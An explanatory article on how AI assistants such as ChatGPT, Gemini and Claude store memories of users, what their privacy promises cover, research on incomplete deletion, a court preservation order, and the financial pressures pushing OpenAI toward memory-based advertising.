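# Will AI assistants' memories of their users stay private as companies seek more revenue?

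## What is an assistant's memory, and what does a promise to keep it private cover?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks through conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude. Early versions kept nothing about the user from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 their makers have added assistant memory, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps and reuses in later conversations. For example, someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes a month later without having to ask for them.

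The makers promise to keep this information private, but they also need income. OpenAI began testing advertisements on its cheaper plans in the United States on 9 February 2026, and *Ads in ChatGPT* gives the cost of serving hundreds of millions of people as the reason. A company that needs income, or a later owner, may come to want to repurpose the stored memories, which means using them for something other than the purpose for which the user shared them. Whether a privacy promise would prevent that depends on its exact wording and on what stops the company from changing it.

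### How a remark becomes a memory

The language model at the core of an assistant is stateless, which means it keeps nothing from one request to the next (Rijo, 2026, *Agent memory*). It produces each answer from the text in its context window (the text it can take in at one time). Other software around the model stores what the assistant remembers.

Irene is an invented user who lives in the United States and has a free account with an assistant. In March 2026 she asks which foods to avoid now that she is eleven weeks pregnant. In April she asks how to pay down $14,000 of credit card debt. In late May she has the assistant rewrite her CV and mentions that her employer doesn't know she is looking for another job. She never asks it to remember any of this.

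The company's servers first store the text of each of Irene's conversations. This is her chat history, which the assistant can later search or summarize. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user picks another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

Software then extracts facts from the conversations. In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, the assistant wrote short notes about the user, called saved memories, and added them to later conversations. It wrote them only during a chat and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process that compiles a picture of the user from many past chats without being asked. OpenAI calls this process dreaming and announced a stronger version in *Dreaming* in June 2026. The process also updates what it has compiled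 as time passes, so a note about a trip planned for July becomes a note about a trip taken in July. The same kind of update might turn Irene's "expecting a baby in October" into "has a newborn", even if she never mentioned a birth.

Claude instead saves individual topics during the chat, each as a short file that the user can open, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, Anthropic keeps health and some other sensitive subjects out of these files. Irene's pregnancy would not be saved there unless she switched on a setting, though the conversation about it would still be in her chat history. Anthropic's listed examples of sensitive subjects don't include debt or a job search.

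When Irene starts a new conversation, software retrieves what the company has stored. It can search for the items that best match her question, or it can simply supply the whole list of notes every time. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models handle stored memories, write the simple version as

*p* = [*M* ∥ *q*]

where *M* is the set of notes about the user, *q* is the new question, and the bars mean that the software joins the two into one text, *p*. The model then produces its answer from *p*. They cite evidence from leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their models, that commercial assistants usually work this way. So if Irene asks in June for an easy hiking route, the text that reaches the model may open with lines stating that she is pregnant, in debt and secretly looking for work, followed by her question about hiking.

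Only some of those lines help with a hiking route. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which notes from one part of a user's life were irrelevant to a question about another. For the median model, the irrelevant notes distorted answers in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failures, so the figure does not predict how often this happens in everyday use. It does show that an assistant can easily use a fact given for one purpose for another, even before anyone at the company has made a commercial decision about it.

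### What else the company may hold

Saved memories and chat history are stored separately, and deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Three other kinds of information raise different problems.

Inferred traits are conclusions that the user never typed. From Irene's chats, software could conclude that she is anxious about money, or that she will want a job with paid parental leave. Google lists "personalised insights" among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, the essayist Gaertner (2026) observes that a memory log records what a system inferred the user meant more than what the user said. Such conclusions can be wrong. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) point out that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile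 a consumer as personal information, just like the consumer's own statements.

Connected accounts are outside sources that the user links to the assistant. ChatGPT, for example, can draw on Gmail. If Irene links her inbox, the assistant can read the clinic's appointment reminders and the card company's late notices, including messages she would never have thought to paste into a chat.

The remaining route is training, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. Loomba and Leong stress that chatting with a model almost never changes its weights. However, a company can later use stored chats for training. Saved notes usually sit in something like an ordinary database, where staff can find and erase a particular person's entries, but the weights of a model trained on Irene's chats contain no entry under her name to look up.

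### Five promises that sound alike

Irene would probably call all of this private and assume the company agrees. Companies actually make several narrower promises, and a company can make one without making the others.

- Not selling the data. Google writes of Gemini, "we do not sell your personal information to anyone". In OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in the version of 18 May, the company states that it does not "sell" personal data, and puts the verb in quotation marks. It adds that it may share limited data with marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites, which users can refuse.
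- Not showing the data to advertisers. OpenAI tells users that advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see chats or memories.
- Not using the data to choose ads. Google currently makes this promise for Gemini chats. OpenAI does not make it to users of its Free and Go plans who have personalized ads switched on: their past chats and memories can help select the ads they see.
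- Not training on the data. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information unless the user turns a setting off. With connected accounts the wording needs especially close reading. In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the company states that it does not directly train its model on a user's emails and photos. PC Gamer quotes a Google support document according to which the company does train on summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from them.
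- Deleting the data on request. OpenAI undertakes to remove deleted data within 30 days, with exceptions for legal, security and safety reasons and for chats that it has already stripped of identifying details for training. Google keeps any chat that a human reviewer has seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

A company can keep the first two promises and still earn money from what Irene told it. Suppose a lender wants to reach people who might take out a debt consolidation loan. It gives the assistant's maker an ad, a description of the customers it wants and a bid. The maker's own software compares that description with the stored notes and places the ad below an answer to Irene, perhaps in a chat about kitchen shelves. At the end of the month the lender gets a count of views and clicks. Irene's debt helped decide where the ad went, and the lender paid the maker to show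 it, but nobody sold her data or let the lender see it.

This is first-party use, in which the company that holds the data uses it without giving it to anyone else. It is also repurposing, because Irene mentioned the debt to get help with a budget. If the lender asked for its ad to be shown to people with debts, and Irene clicks it and fills in a form, the lender can guess that she has debts even though the assistant's maker never disclosed her chats.

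OpenAI's present rules give her pregnancy some protection, but they give less to her debt and her job search, the two facts that a lender or a recruitment site would pay to access. The company keeps ads away from conversations on sensitive topics, which it lists as personal health, mental health and politics. It also states in its US policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users.

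### What stands behind a promise

Two companies can make the same privacy promise but give users very different protection, because the promise may depend on a policy, a legal duty or the design of the system.

Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and adds, "If this changes, we will communicate it clearly to you." This promises to tell users about a change, but not to ask them first. The commitment rests on policy. Such a policy describes what the company does now and may well be sincere, but it lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it.

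The law can limit a company's choices about how it uses personal data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names the user's consent as the legal basis for personalizing ads, and users may withdraw that consent. In the United States, OpenAI offers a setting that turns personalization off. European data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data, so OpenAI could not remove that requirement by changing its policy, even though the two arrangements may look similar to users.

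A contract can also create a duty, though mostly to customers with bargaining power. OpenAI's agreements with business customers, rather than its consumer privacy policies, govern the content it processes for them. But these agreements may not cover every feature. For example, federal health privacy law requires a hospital in the United States to have a business associate agreement with an outside company that handles its patient records. OpenAI warns customers with this agreement that it does not cover ChatGPT's improved memory and that staff should not enter patient information when using that feature. Irene has no negotiated contract, only the company's standard terms.

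The remaining possibility is a design under which the company cannot read the data. A change of policy would then make little difference, because the company would have nothing legible to repurpose. The drawback is that some features stop working. Organizations on Claude's Enterprise plan can manage their own encryption keys, but those that do cannot search past chats because the content is encrypted, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. This is only a partial example, since the model still has to process the readable text of each new message to answer it. Any design meant to prevent the company from reading the data has to address that processing as well as storage.

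### The clauses that let data and promises move

Most of what protects Irene is policy, and two standard clauses determine how durable a policy is.

A transfer clause lets user data pass to a buyer in a merger, asset sale or bankruptcy. OpenAI's version, which is the same in its US and European policies, covers strategic transactions, reorganization, bankruptcy, receivership and the handover of a service to another provider. During negotiations, OpenAI may disclose personal data to the other side and its advisers as part of their checks. When the deal closes, the data may go to the successor with the other assets. OpenAI also states in its US policy that it does not "sell" personal data, but this does not mean that no buyer will ever hold the data.

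OpenAI requires its affiliates, including any company that controls it, to use personal data in line with its privacy policy. It does not require this of a successor. A company that bought OpenAI itself, rather than its assets, would become an affiliate and have to follow the policy, but it would also control the policy.

A modification clause makes that control valuable because it lets the company change its terms later on its own. OpenAI reserves the right to update its privacy policy "from time to time" and promises to post the new version and its effective date on the same page unless the law requires another kind of notice. It updated the policy several times in 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI first stated explicitly in the 30 April version that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners. Another version followed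 on 18 May, and ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, recorded one effective 10 September.

If Irene's assistant is ChatGPT, she mentioned her pregnancy under one version of the policy and her job search under another, with a third in force for a few weeks in between. The modification clause doesn't distinguish between data OpenAI collected before a change and data it collects afterwards, so unless the law does, the September version governs everything she said in the spring.

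## What do assistants record, and can users see and delete it?

A new policy can only apply to information the company still has, so Irene could protect herself by checking what her assistant has kept and deleting whatever she doesn't want it to have. Researchers tested both steps in 2026 and found that neither works as well as a user would expect from the settings menu.

### What assistants save

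ChatGPT users can ask OpenAI for a copy of their data, which in Europe is a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data that 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested and donated to research. The files of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memories. To check whether users had asked for these memories, the researchers searched the user's message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found an explicit request in only 84 cases, which means ChatGPT saved the other 96% without an explicit request.

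A search for exact keywords misses requests with typing errors. Zaman and Hoque (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 2026) allowed for such errors, searched in several languages, and got almost the same result in a very different population. They used chat histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The assistant had stored memories about 766 of them. Of 7,051 memory updates, 95.36% were made without a command from the user.

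OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might save things without being asked, but it also said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. OpenAI now acknowledges on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. The study labeled 28% of the memories as containing personal data under the GDPR, most often names. A language model did the labeling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time, so these figures are approximate. The share that legally counts as personal data is probably much higher, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and each of these memories belongs to someone's account.

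About half of the memories (52%) also contained psychological information, mostly about what the user wanted. One recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Most memories were faithful to what people had typed, but some included inferences. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

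Zaman and Hoque, who focused on health, report health disclosures in 41% of memory updates, but this figure is hard to accept. Most of those disclosures were an age, gender or occupation that the user gave as background. The model that classified the updates also put 82% of them in its lowest risk category, meant for text with no personal health data, which is inconsistent because the two shares add up to more than 100%. The paper's examples are more informative. In one, with identifying details altered, a question about a passing illness became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". An assistant could turn Irene's question about food in early pregnancy into a lasting description of her in the same way.

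### What users can see

Both studies relied on saved memories, which users could read one by one. ChatGPT now uses the dreaming process by default and shows users a summary instead, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that may leave out details. Zaman and Hoque add that, as far as they can tell, the data users can export no longer includes the memory entries. Outsiders who want to know what the new system stores mostly have to ask the assistant.

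In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, ranging from a favorite food to a passport number and a medical history. They chose rare values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. The researchers logged in to each account by hand, and software then submitted messages that mentioned the facts while asking for ordinary help, such as drafting an email. Including the later questioning, the experiment took about 3,800 sessions.

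The researchers next deleted the chat history but left the assistants' longer-term memory in place. They compared the attributes shown on each memory page with those the assistant revealed when asked about each one by name. ChatGPT's page showed 33 of the 83 attributes, but ChatGPT revealed 59 when asked. Across the five assistants, the pages showed an average of 21% of the attributes, about half of the 42% revealed by questioning. In the paper's abstract, this gap is given as "around 20%". That figure is the difference in percentage points (21.2), but it could be misread as the share of stored attributes that users couldn't see.

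| Assistant | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes revealed when asked by name | Answers revealing an attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 2.1% |

The first two columns of figures come from ordinary conversations. The last column averages several rounds of questioning, including prompts designed to draw out the facts. Much of the average gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, whose memory pages showed none of the attributes, while Claude had no gap.

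Asking an assistant "What do you remember about me?" does not reliably produce a full list. ChatGPT listed 26 attributes, fewer than its own page displayed, and Claude listed only 5.

Pasted text can also lead assistants to save more about a user. When the invented users pasted in documents containing phrases like "remember", the share of attributes stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. If Irene pastes in a letter from her clinic that ends "please remember to bring your insurance card", the assistant may treat that sentence as an instruction to save the letter's contents.

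### What remains after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then used each company's deletion controls, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still revealed something. After ordinary conversations, ChatGPT gave the correct attribute in 26.7% of answers to direct questions, including details about illness, drug use and estrangement from parents. Claude did so in 0.6%. Gemini revealed nothing in response to direct questions, but did in response to more devious ones.

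Deletion was incomplete after two days, but it may have finished later, since OpenAI allows itself 30 days. The researchers could observe only the assistants' answers, not the companies' databases, and they tested only two invented people. They also report no comparison account that had never received the facts, so some correct answers may have been guesses, which is unlikely for a rare bowel disease but quite possible for something like living with a partner. It is also hard to explain why Copilot revealed far less after the sessions with pasted text than after the ordinary ones (1.9% of direct answers against 23.8%), even though it had stored more. I would not rely much on the ranking of the assistants.

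Deletion might fail for several ordinary reasons. The same fact can be stored in more than one place. If Irene uploads her credit card statement and then deletes the chat, a copy may remain in her file library, as OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains. Disconnecting her email account stops further access but doesn't delete the conversations that already used her messages. The option "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT's summary sounds like deletion, but it only makes the assistant less likely to bring the subject up.

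Deleting a record does not remove any summaries that software has made from it, as Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey of research on assistant memory. To remove those, the company has to keep track of which chat each summary came from.

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. It says backups of files in organizations' workspaces may last up to 30 days after deletion, or longer if security or the law requires it.

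Training is the hardest case, because deleting a chat does not undo training that has already used it. In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, warns that a company may have to retrain or delete a model to erase someone's data. Training probably doesn't explain what the researchers saw after 48 hours, since companies rarely retrain a model that fast. Leftover copies and summaries are a more likely cause.

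Information can also leave the company in emails the assistant sends, which users cannot delete from someone else's inbox. In a separate test, Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails and used prompts meant to draw out remembered facts. Of the 83 attributes, 59 reached the recipient at least once, although the conversations had not mentioned them.

### When a court forbids deletion

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang overrode OpenAI's deletion promise by ordering the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the court wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. OpenAI began keeping deleted and temporary chats that May but did not tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI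 privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their content, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). If someone with a free account like Irene's deleted a chat that June, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI kept a copy.

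OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Judge Stein, who heard the challenge, was not persuaded and noted that the company's terms allow it to keep data for legal reasons, Dataconomy reported. The order therefore fell within an exception users had already accepted.

An agreement between the parties ended the broad duty in October 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer had to preserve chats marked for deletion from 26 September onward. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from accounts the Times had flagged. In an update on 22 October 2025, OpenAI said that it would continue to store limited data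 from April to September that year, and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations, and the Times originally asked for 1.4 billion of them. After losing an appeal, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs access to 20 million, after running a process to remove or mask identifying details, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The users whose chats were in the sample had no part in the dispute. OpenAI is a party to the case and its account is hostile to the newspaper, but it is describing its own compliance when it reports what it handed over.

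### What users can do

Irene's best option is to decide before she types whether to use a temporary chat. A temporary chat does not create memories, and OpenAI does not train on it while it remains temporary. It can still draw on existing memories unless she selects "Unpersonalized" at the start, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. To keep the text from the company altogether, she would need stronger protection, such as encryption or storage on her own device.

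Switching memory off stops ChatGPT from using it to personalize answers, but her past chats stay on OpenAI's servers. If she switches it back on, ChatGPT can build new memories from them. For someone worried about what a future owner might do, the stored chats matter more than whether ChatGPT uses them now.

Deleting early is more useful than waiting for bad news, provided that the user deletes the chat, the saved memory, any uploaded files and the entry in the summary. Customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe hurried to delete their data when it went bankrupt, but if an OpenAI user waits for similar news, the company may already have stripped some of her chats of identifying details, which exempts them from its deletion promise. A court order can also arrive without warning. OpenAI could not recover chats it had already erased before the 2025 order, so people who had deleted theirs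 a few months earlier were better off than those who did so in June.

She can also reword sensitive questions. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tried it on about 36 questions that had produced memories. A language model judged that the new version revealed less about the user in at least 94% of cases, and human reviewers found roughly nine in ten of the answers still useful. The researchers did not check whether ChatGPT would have saved fewer memories from the reworded questions. The Nirvana example suggests that it can draw conclusions about a user from a general question too, and a dozen impersonal questions about pregnancy would still point to a pregnancy. Rewording also works badly when the answer depends on a personal detail. Irene can't get a repayment plan, for example, without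 giving the size of her debt.

Exporting her data would give her a record of her conversations, but perhaps not of the assistant's memories of her. She might also want to move those memories to a competing assistant. Gaertner describes a tool that Google launched for this in March 2026. Gemini supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into the old assistant. The old assistant writes out what it has stored, and the user pastes that text into Gemini.

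This copies the memories without removing them from the old assistant. Two companies would then have records of Irene's pregnancy, debt and job search, each under its own privacy policy, which it can change. The new copy may also be less complete, because it depends on the kind of general question that got only 26 of 83 attributes from ChatGPT. If she wants to leave the first company, she has to check that the import worked and then separately delete everything from the old assistant.

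## Why might a company start using stored memories in new ways?

Suppose Irene told her assistant about her debt partly because the company that makes it had promised to keep such things private. The promise helped the company too, since people say more to an assistant they trust. But once the debt is on the company's servers, the company no longer needs the promise to get that information, and keeping the promise means giving up whatever a lender would pay to reach her.

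A company can sincerely promise in March to limit how it uses memories, then want to relax that promise by December, when it already has the information the promise helped it collect. Economists call this a commitment problem. Users who expect the company to relax its promise will tell the assistant less, so the company itself would benefit from a way to make the promise binding.

A company has reasons to keep its word about how it uses stored memories. If it started using them in new ways, some users would leave, and others would stay but confide less. A simple model shows when losing users would be enough to deter the company.

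### When relaxing a promise pays

Suppose a company earns a margin *m* from each user per year, after the cost of serving them. It is considering a change, such as using stored memories to choose ads. If it goes ahead, a share *d* of its users will leave, and each user who stays will bring in an extra *a* per year. The company now earns *m* per user. After the change it would earn (1 − *d*)(*m* + *a*) per original user, which is more than *m* if

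*a* > *m*·*d* / (1 − *d*)

The numbers that follow in this model are invented. Suppose *m* is $20 and *d* is 5%. Out of every 100 users, five leave, and the company loses $100 of yearly margin. It has to earn that $100 from the other 95, so the threshold is about $1.05 per remaining user.

The change may also bring a one-time penalty *F* per original user, such as a fine, legal costs or damage to the company's name. To compare a single cost with yearly income, the model needs a discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. When δ is 0.9, an income of $1 a year, starting now and continuing indefinitely, is worth $10 today. A penalty of $10 is therefore equivalent to losing $1 every year, and the condition becomes

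*a* > (*m*·*d* + (1 − δ)*F*) / (1 − *d*)

With the same margin and the same departures, the threshold roughly doubles, to $2.11.

| Invented case | *m* | *d* | Threshold for *a*, no penalty | Threshold for *a*, *F* = $10 and δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 | 5% | $1.05 | $2.11 |
| Users find it hard to leave | $20 | 1% | $0.20 | $1.21 |
| Users leave easily | $20 | 30% | $8.57 | $10.00 |
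| Free user who covers their own cost | $0 | 5% | $0 | $1.05 |
| Free user who costs $5 a year | −$5 | 5% | −$0.26 | $0.79 |

Free users are the most exposed to this change. In the last row, without a penalty, the change would be profitable even if it brought in no revenue, because the company saves money on everyone who leaves. Real companies have other reasons to keep free users, since some subscribe later and their chats can help train models. But Irene has no subscription to cancel, so the company would lose much less money if she left than if a paying customer did.

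The second row shows the effect of lock-in, which is anything that makes it hard to leave. Memory creates lock-in because a new assistant would have to learn Irene's diet, finances and work history from scratch. Import tools reduce this work but may not eliminate it. And people leave over a change only if they notice it. If Irene sees an ad for a loan below an answer about kitchen shelves, she may not connect it with a conversation from April.

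Under the formula, a company close to insolvency is less deterred by damage to its reputation only if that damage comes late. If δ falls to 0.5, the threshold in the starting case rises from $2.11 to $6.32, because the penalty comes at once while the extra income arrives over many years. If the penalty instead arrives after five years, the threshold is $1.67 for the patient company and $1.22 for the one close to insolvency, which is close to the figure with no penalty. So a company that is short of cash will favor changes that bring in money quickly and cause trouble later, such as selling its data for a lump sum.

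The model leaves out users who stay but confide less, which would reduce *a* over time. It also treats *d* as fixed, although a rival could raise it by advertising its own restraint.

### How strong the pressure is

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the previous quarter.

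Those figures exclude share-based pay. With it included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion and Anthropic lost $567 million, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. Anthropic's figure comes from its prospectus, and OpenAI's from Financial Times reporting. Both companies' costs include training new models as well as running existing ones, so they can't be used to work out the cost of serving one free user.

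OpenAI's plans depend on very fast growth. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI forecasts $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times the $35 billion it expects for 2026, and could use up $45 billion of cash this year and $40 billion next year. But its annualized revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. The quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*.

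(Many outlets gave a figure of $70 billion in September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the difference to accounting. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. The higher figure put OpenAI on Anthropic's basis.)

Investors have also become harder to persuade. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reports that in September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but has since lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because interest fell short. OpenAI now plans to list on the stock market in the first half of 2027, which would give it access to more money but also require it to publish its results every quarter. "People are checking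 your balance sheet," its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said of public companies in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence*, in the trade publication MediaPost, predicts that the listing will add to the pressure to make money from advertising. Scrutiny could also encourage caution, since shareholders dislike fines, but they would see disappointing sales within three months, while a loss of trust might take years to show up in the accounts.

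Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue reached $1 billion in August 2026, less than 200 days after launch. Sarah Friar said in early December that it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and had risen to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* points out that the $3 billion figure may be a seasonal peak.

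The $2 billion is about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, or somewhat less than $2 per year for each of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT each week. This per-person figure is close to several of the thresholds in the table, but the thresholds are based on invented numbers, and the figure is revenue, not profit. It also includes revenue from all ads, even those that OpenAI chooses from the current conversation alone. In the model, *a* would be only the extra income from also using memories, which could be much smaller.

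Advertisers may push for better targeting. Days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure for ChatGPT ads, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). A company facing such complaints can lower its ad prices or improve its targeting by using the memories it already stores.

### The case against advertising

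Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She explained her resignation in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She did not object to advertising itself. In a passage quoted by Futurism, she wrote that "AI is expensive to run, and ads can be a critical source of revenue."

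She objected to OpenAI building advertising on what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes her calling these disclosures "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She argued that advertising based on this archive could be used to manipulate people. She also did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

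This is the commitment problem as seen by a former employee. Much of the archive dates from before the ads, so users couldn't take them into account when deciding what to say. OpenAI's history gives some support to her distrust. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort". That was not a promise about anyone's data, and a company with OpenAI's losses could argue that it had reached its last resort. But it shows that a company's stated reluctance may not last once it needs money.

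In Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist expect AI companies to follow Google, which typically gets 80% to 90% of its revenue from advertising. They think Google's search results now serve the company better than its users, and that an assistant could do more harm than a page of links because it can respond to a person's particular doubts. If it recommends a hotel chain, the user can't easily tell whether the chain paid for the mention.

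An analysis of 121 randomized trials found AI models to be about as persuasive as people. That shows what a model could do if its maker directed it to sell something, but not that labeled ads below an answer have the same effect. OpenAI says that its ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, so the worry about persuasion depends on whether it keeps that promise, which it could later want to relax. Stored memories would make the worry more serious, because a model could tailor its pitch to a user who is pregnant, in debt and looking for work.

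### The case for advertising, and for restraint

The main argument for ads, and the one OpenAI gives, is that someone has to pay for free users. Snyder, privacy counsel at the NAI, a trade association for advertising technology companies, writes in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that subscriptions and business customers may not bring in enough to keep access cheap for the public. The NAI's members include companies that work on ChatGPT's ads, so it has an interest in defending ads, but OpenAI's losses make the argument plausible. Without ads, Irene might get a worse assistant or none at all.

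But this is an argument for showing ads, which a company can do without using anyone's memories. Snyder distinguishes between matching an ad to the topic of the current conversation, as a search engine does, and turning what a person wrote into a lasting profile for use in other conversations. Someone who asks for a hotel in Lisbon has already revealed what an advertiser most needs to know. If most ad revenue comes from requests like that, the company would give up little by not using memories. Otherwise, the need to fund free access becomes a reason to use them. Snyder favors using the least specific information that is sufficient, and asks whether companies will keep sensitive topics free of ads "under commercial pressure".

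Google showed restraint in 2017, when it said it would stop using the content of Gmail messages to personalize ads, even though it depended on advertising, as it still does. It still had people's searches, so the emails may have added little (a low *a* in the model). OpenAI has fewer other sources of information about its users, so it may find it harder to give up using their chats.

Some companies also have a commercial reason to avoid ads. Anthropic presents Claude as ad-free and mocked OpenAI's decision to show ads in commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl. This gives unhappy ChatGPT users an alternative and would make it more damaging for Anthropic to introduce ads later. Schneier and his co-author argue that companies selling paid assistants must earn customers' trust through commitments they keep "consistently and verifiably". Anthropic's smaller losses make it easier to stay ad-free,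 but it has signed computing deals that Mills says will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The other restraint comes from business customers. They now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to its president, Greg Brockman, and a scandal over private conversations could drive some of them away. In the model, that would be a large *F*. It is less clear how much this helps Irene, because a company can honor every business contract while changing the terms for people on free accounts. Her memories are better protected only if business customers see a broken promise to consumers as a sign that the company might also break its promises to them.

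## How are assistants' memories and chats already used for advertising and training?

OpenAI already gives its business customers different terms from ordinary users. Organizations that pay for ChatGPT see no ads, while people on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, may see them below answers. Other companies have also changed their terms for ordinary users, though not always the same ones. The table shows which of the five promises each company makes to someone like Irene. It includes Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

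| Company | Promises | Does not promise | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Free and Go) | No sale; advertisers see only totals; deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | To keep chats and memories out of ad selection, or out of training, unless the user changes a setting | Ads since February 2026 |
| Google (Gemini) | No sale; chats not used to choose ads; deletion, except of chats that a reviewer has seen | To keep chats out of training | No change to the ad promise so far |
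| Anthropic (Claude) | No sale; no ads in Claude; deletion | To keep chats out of training, unless the user declines | Training on consumer chats since 2025 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No sale | To keep chats out of ad selection or training | Chats used to choose ads since December 2025 |

All four promise not to sell the data, so that promise doesn't help a user choose between them. The promises companies have changed are about ads and training.

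### How ads reached ChatGPT

Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024. That November, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* reported that OpenAI was not then interested in putting ads into ChatGPT's conversations. The campaign group advised taking this "with a pinch of salt". Facebook and Instagram had also started without ads, and OpenAI had hired a former head of Google's search advertising earlier that year.

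OpenAI announced its ad test on 16 January 2026 and began it in the United States on 9 February, 21 months after Altman's remark. Snyder notes that by March it planned to show ads to every Free and Go user in the country. In early August, Teixeira (2026) told Brazilian readers in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* that ads were arriving, for adults only. By the end of that month, OpenAI had updated its European privacy policy to cover advertising.

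### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Suppose Irene asks how much weight a kitchen shelf can hold. OpenAI's system compares the topic and apparent purpose of her conversation with each ad's title, text and landing page. It also considers the advertiser's hints and targeting choices. If several ads qualify, it ranks them by factors including relevance and the advertisers' bids. Irene then sees a labeled ad below the answer, perhaps for wall brackets.

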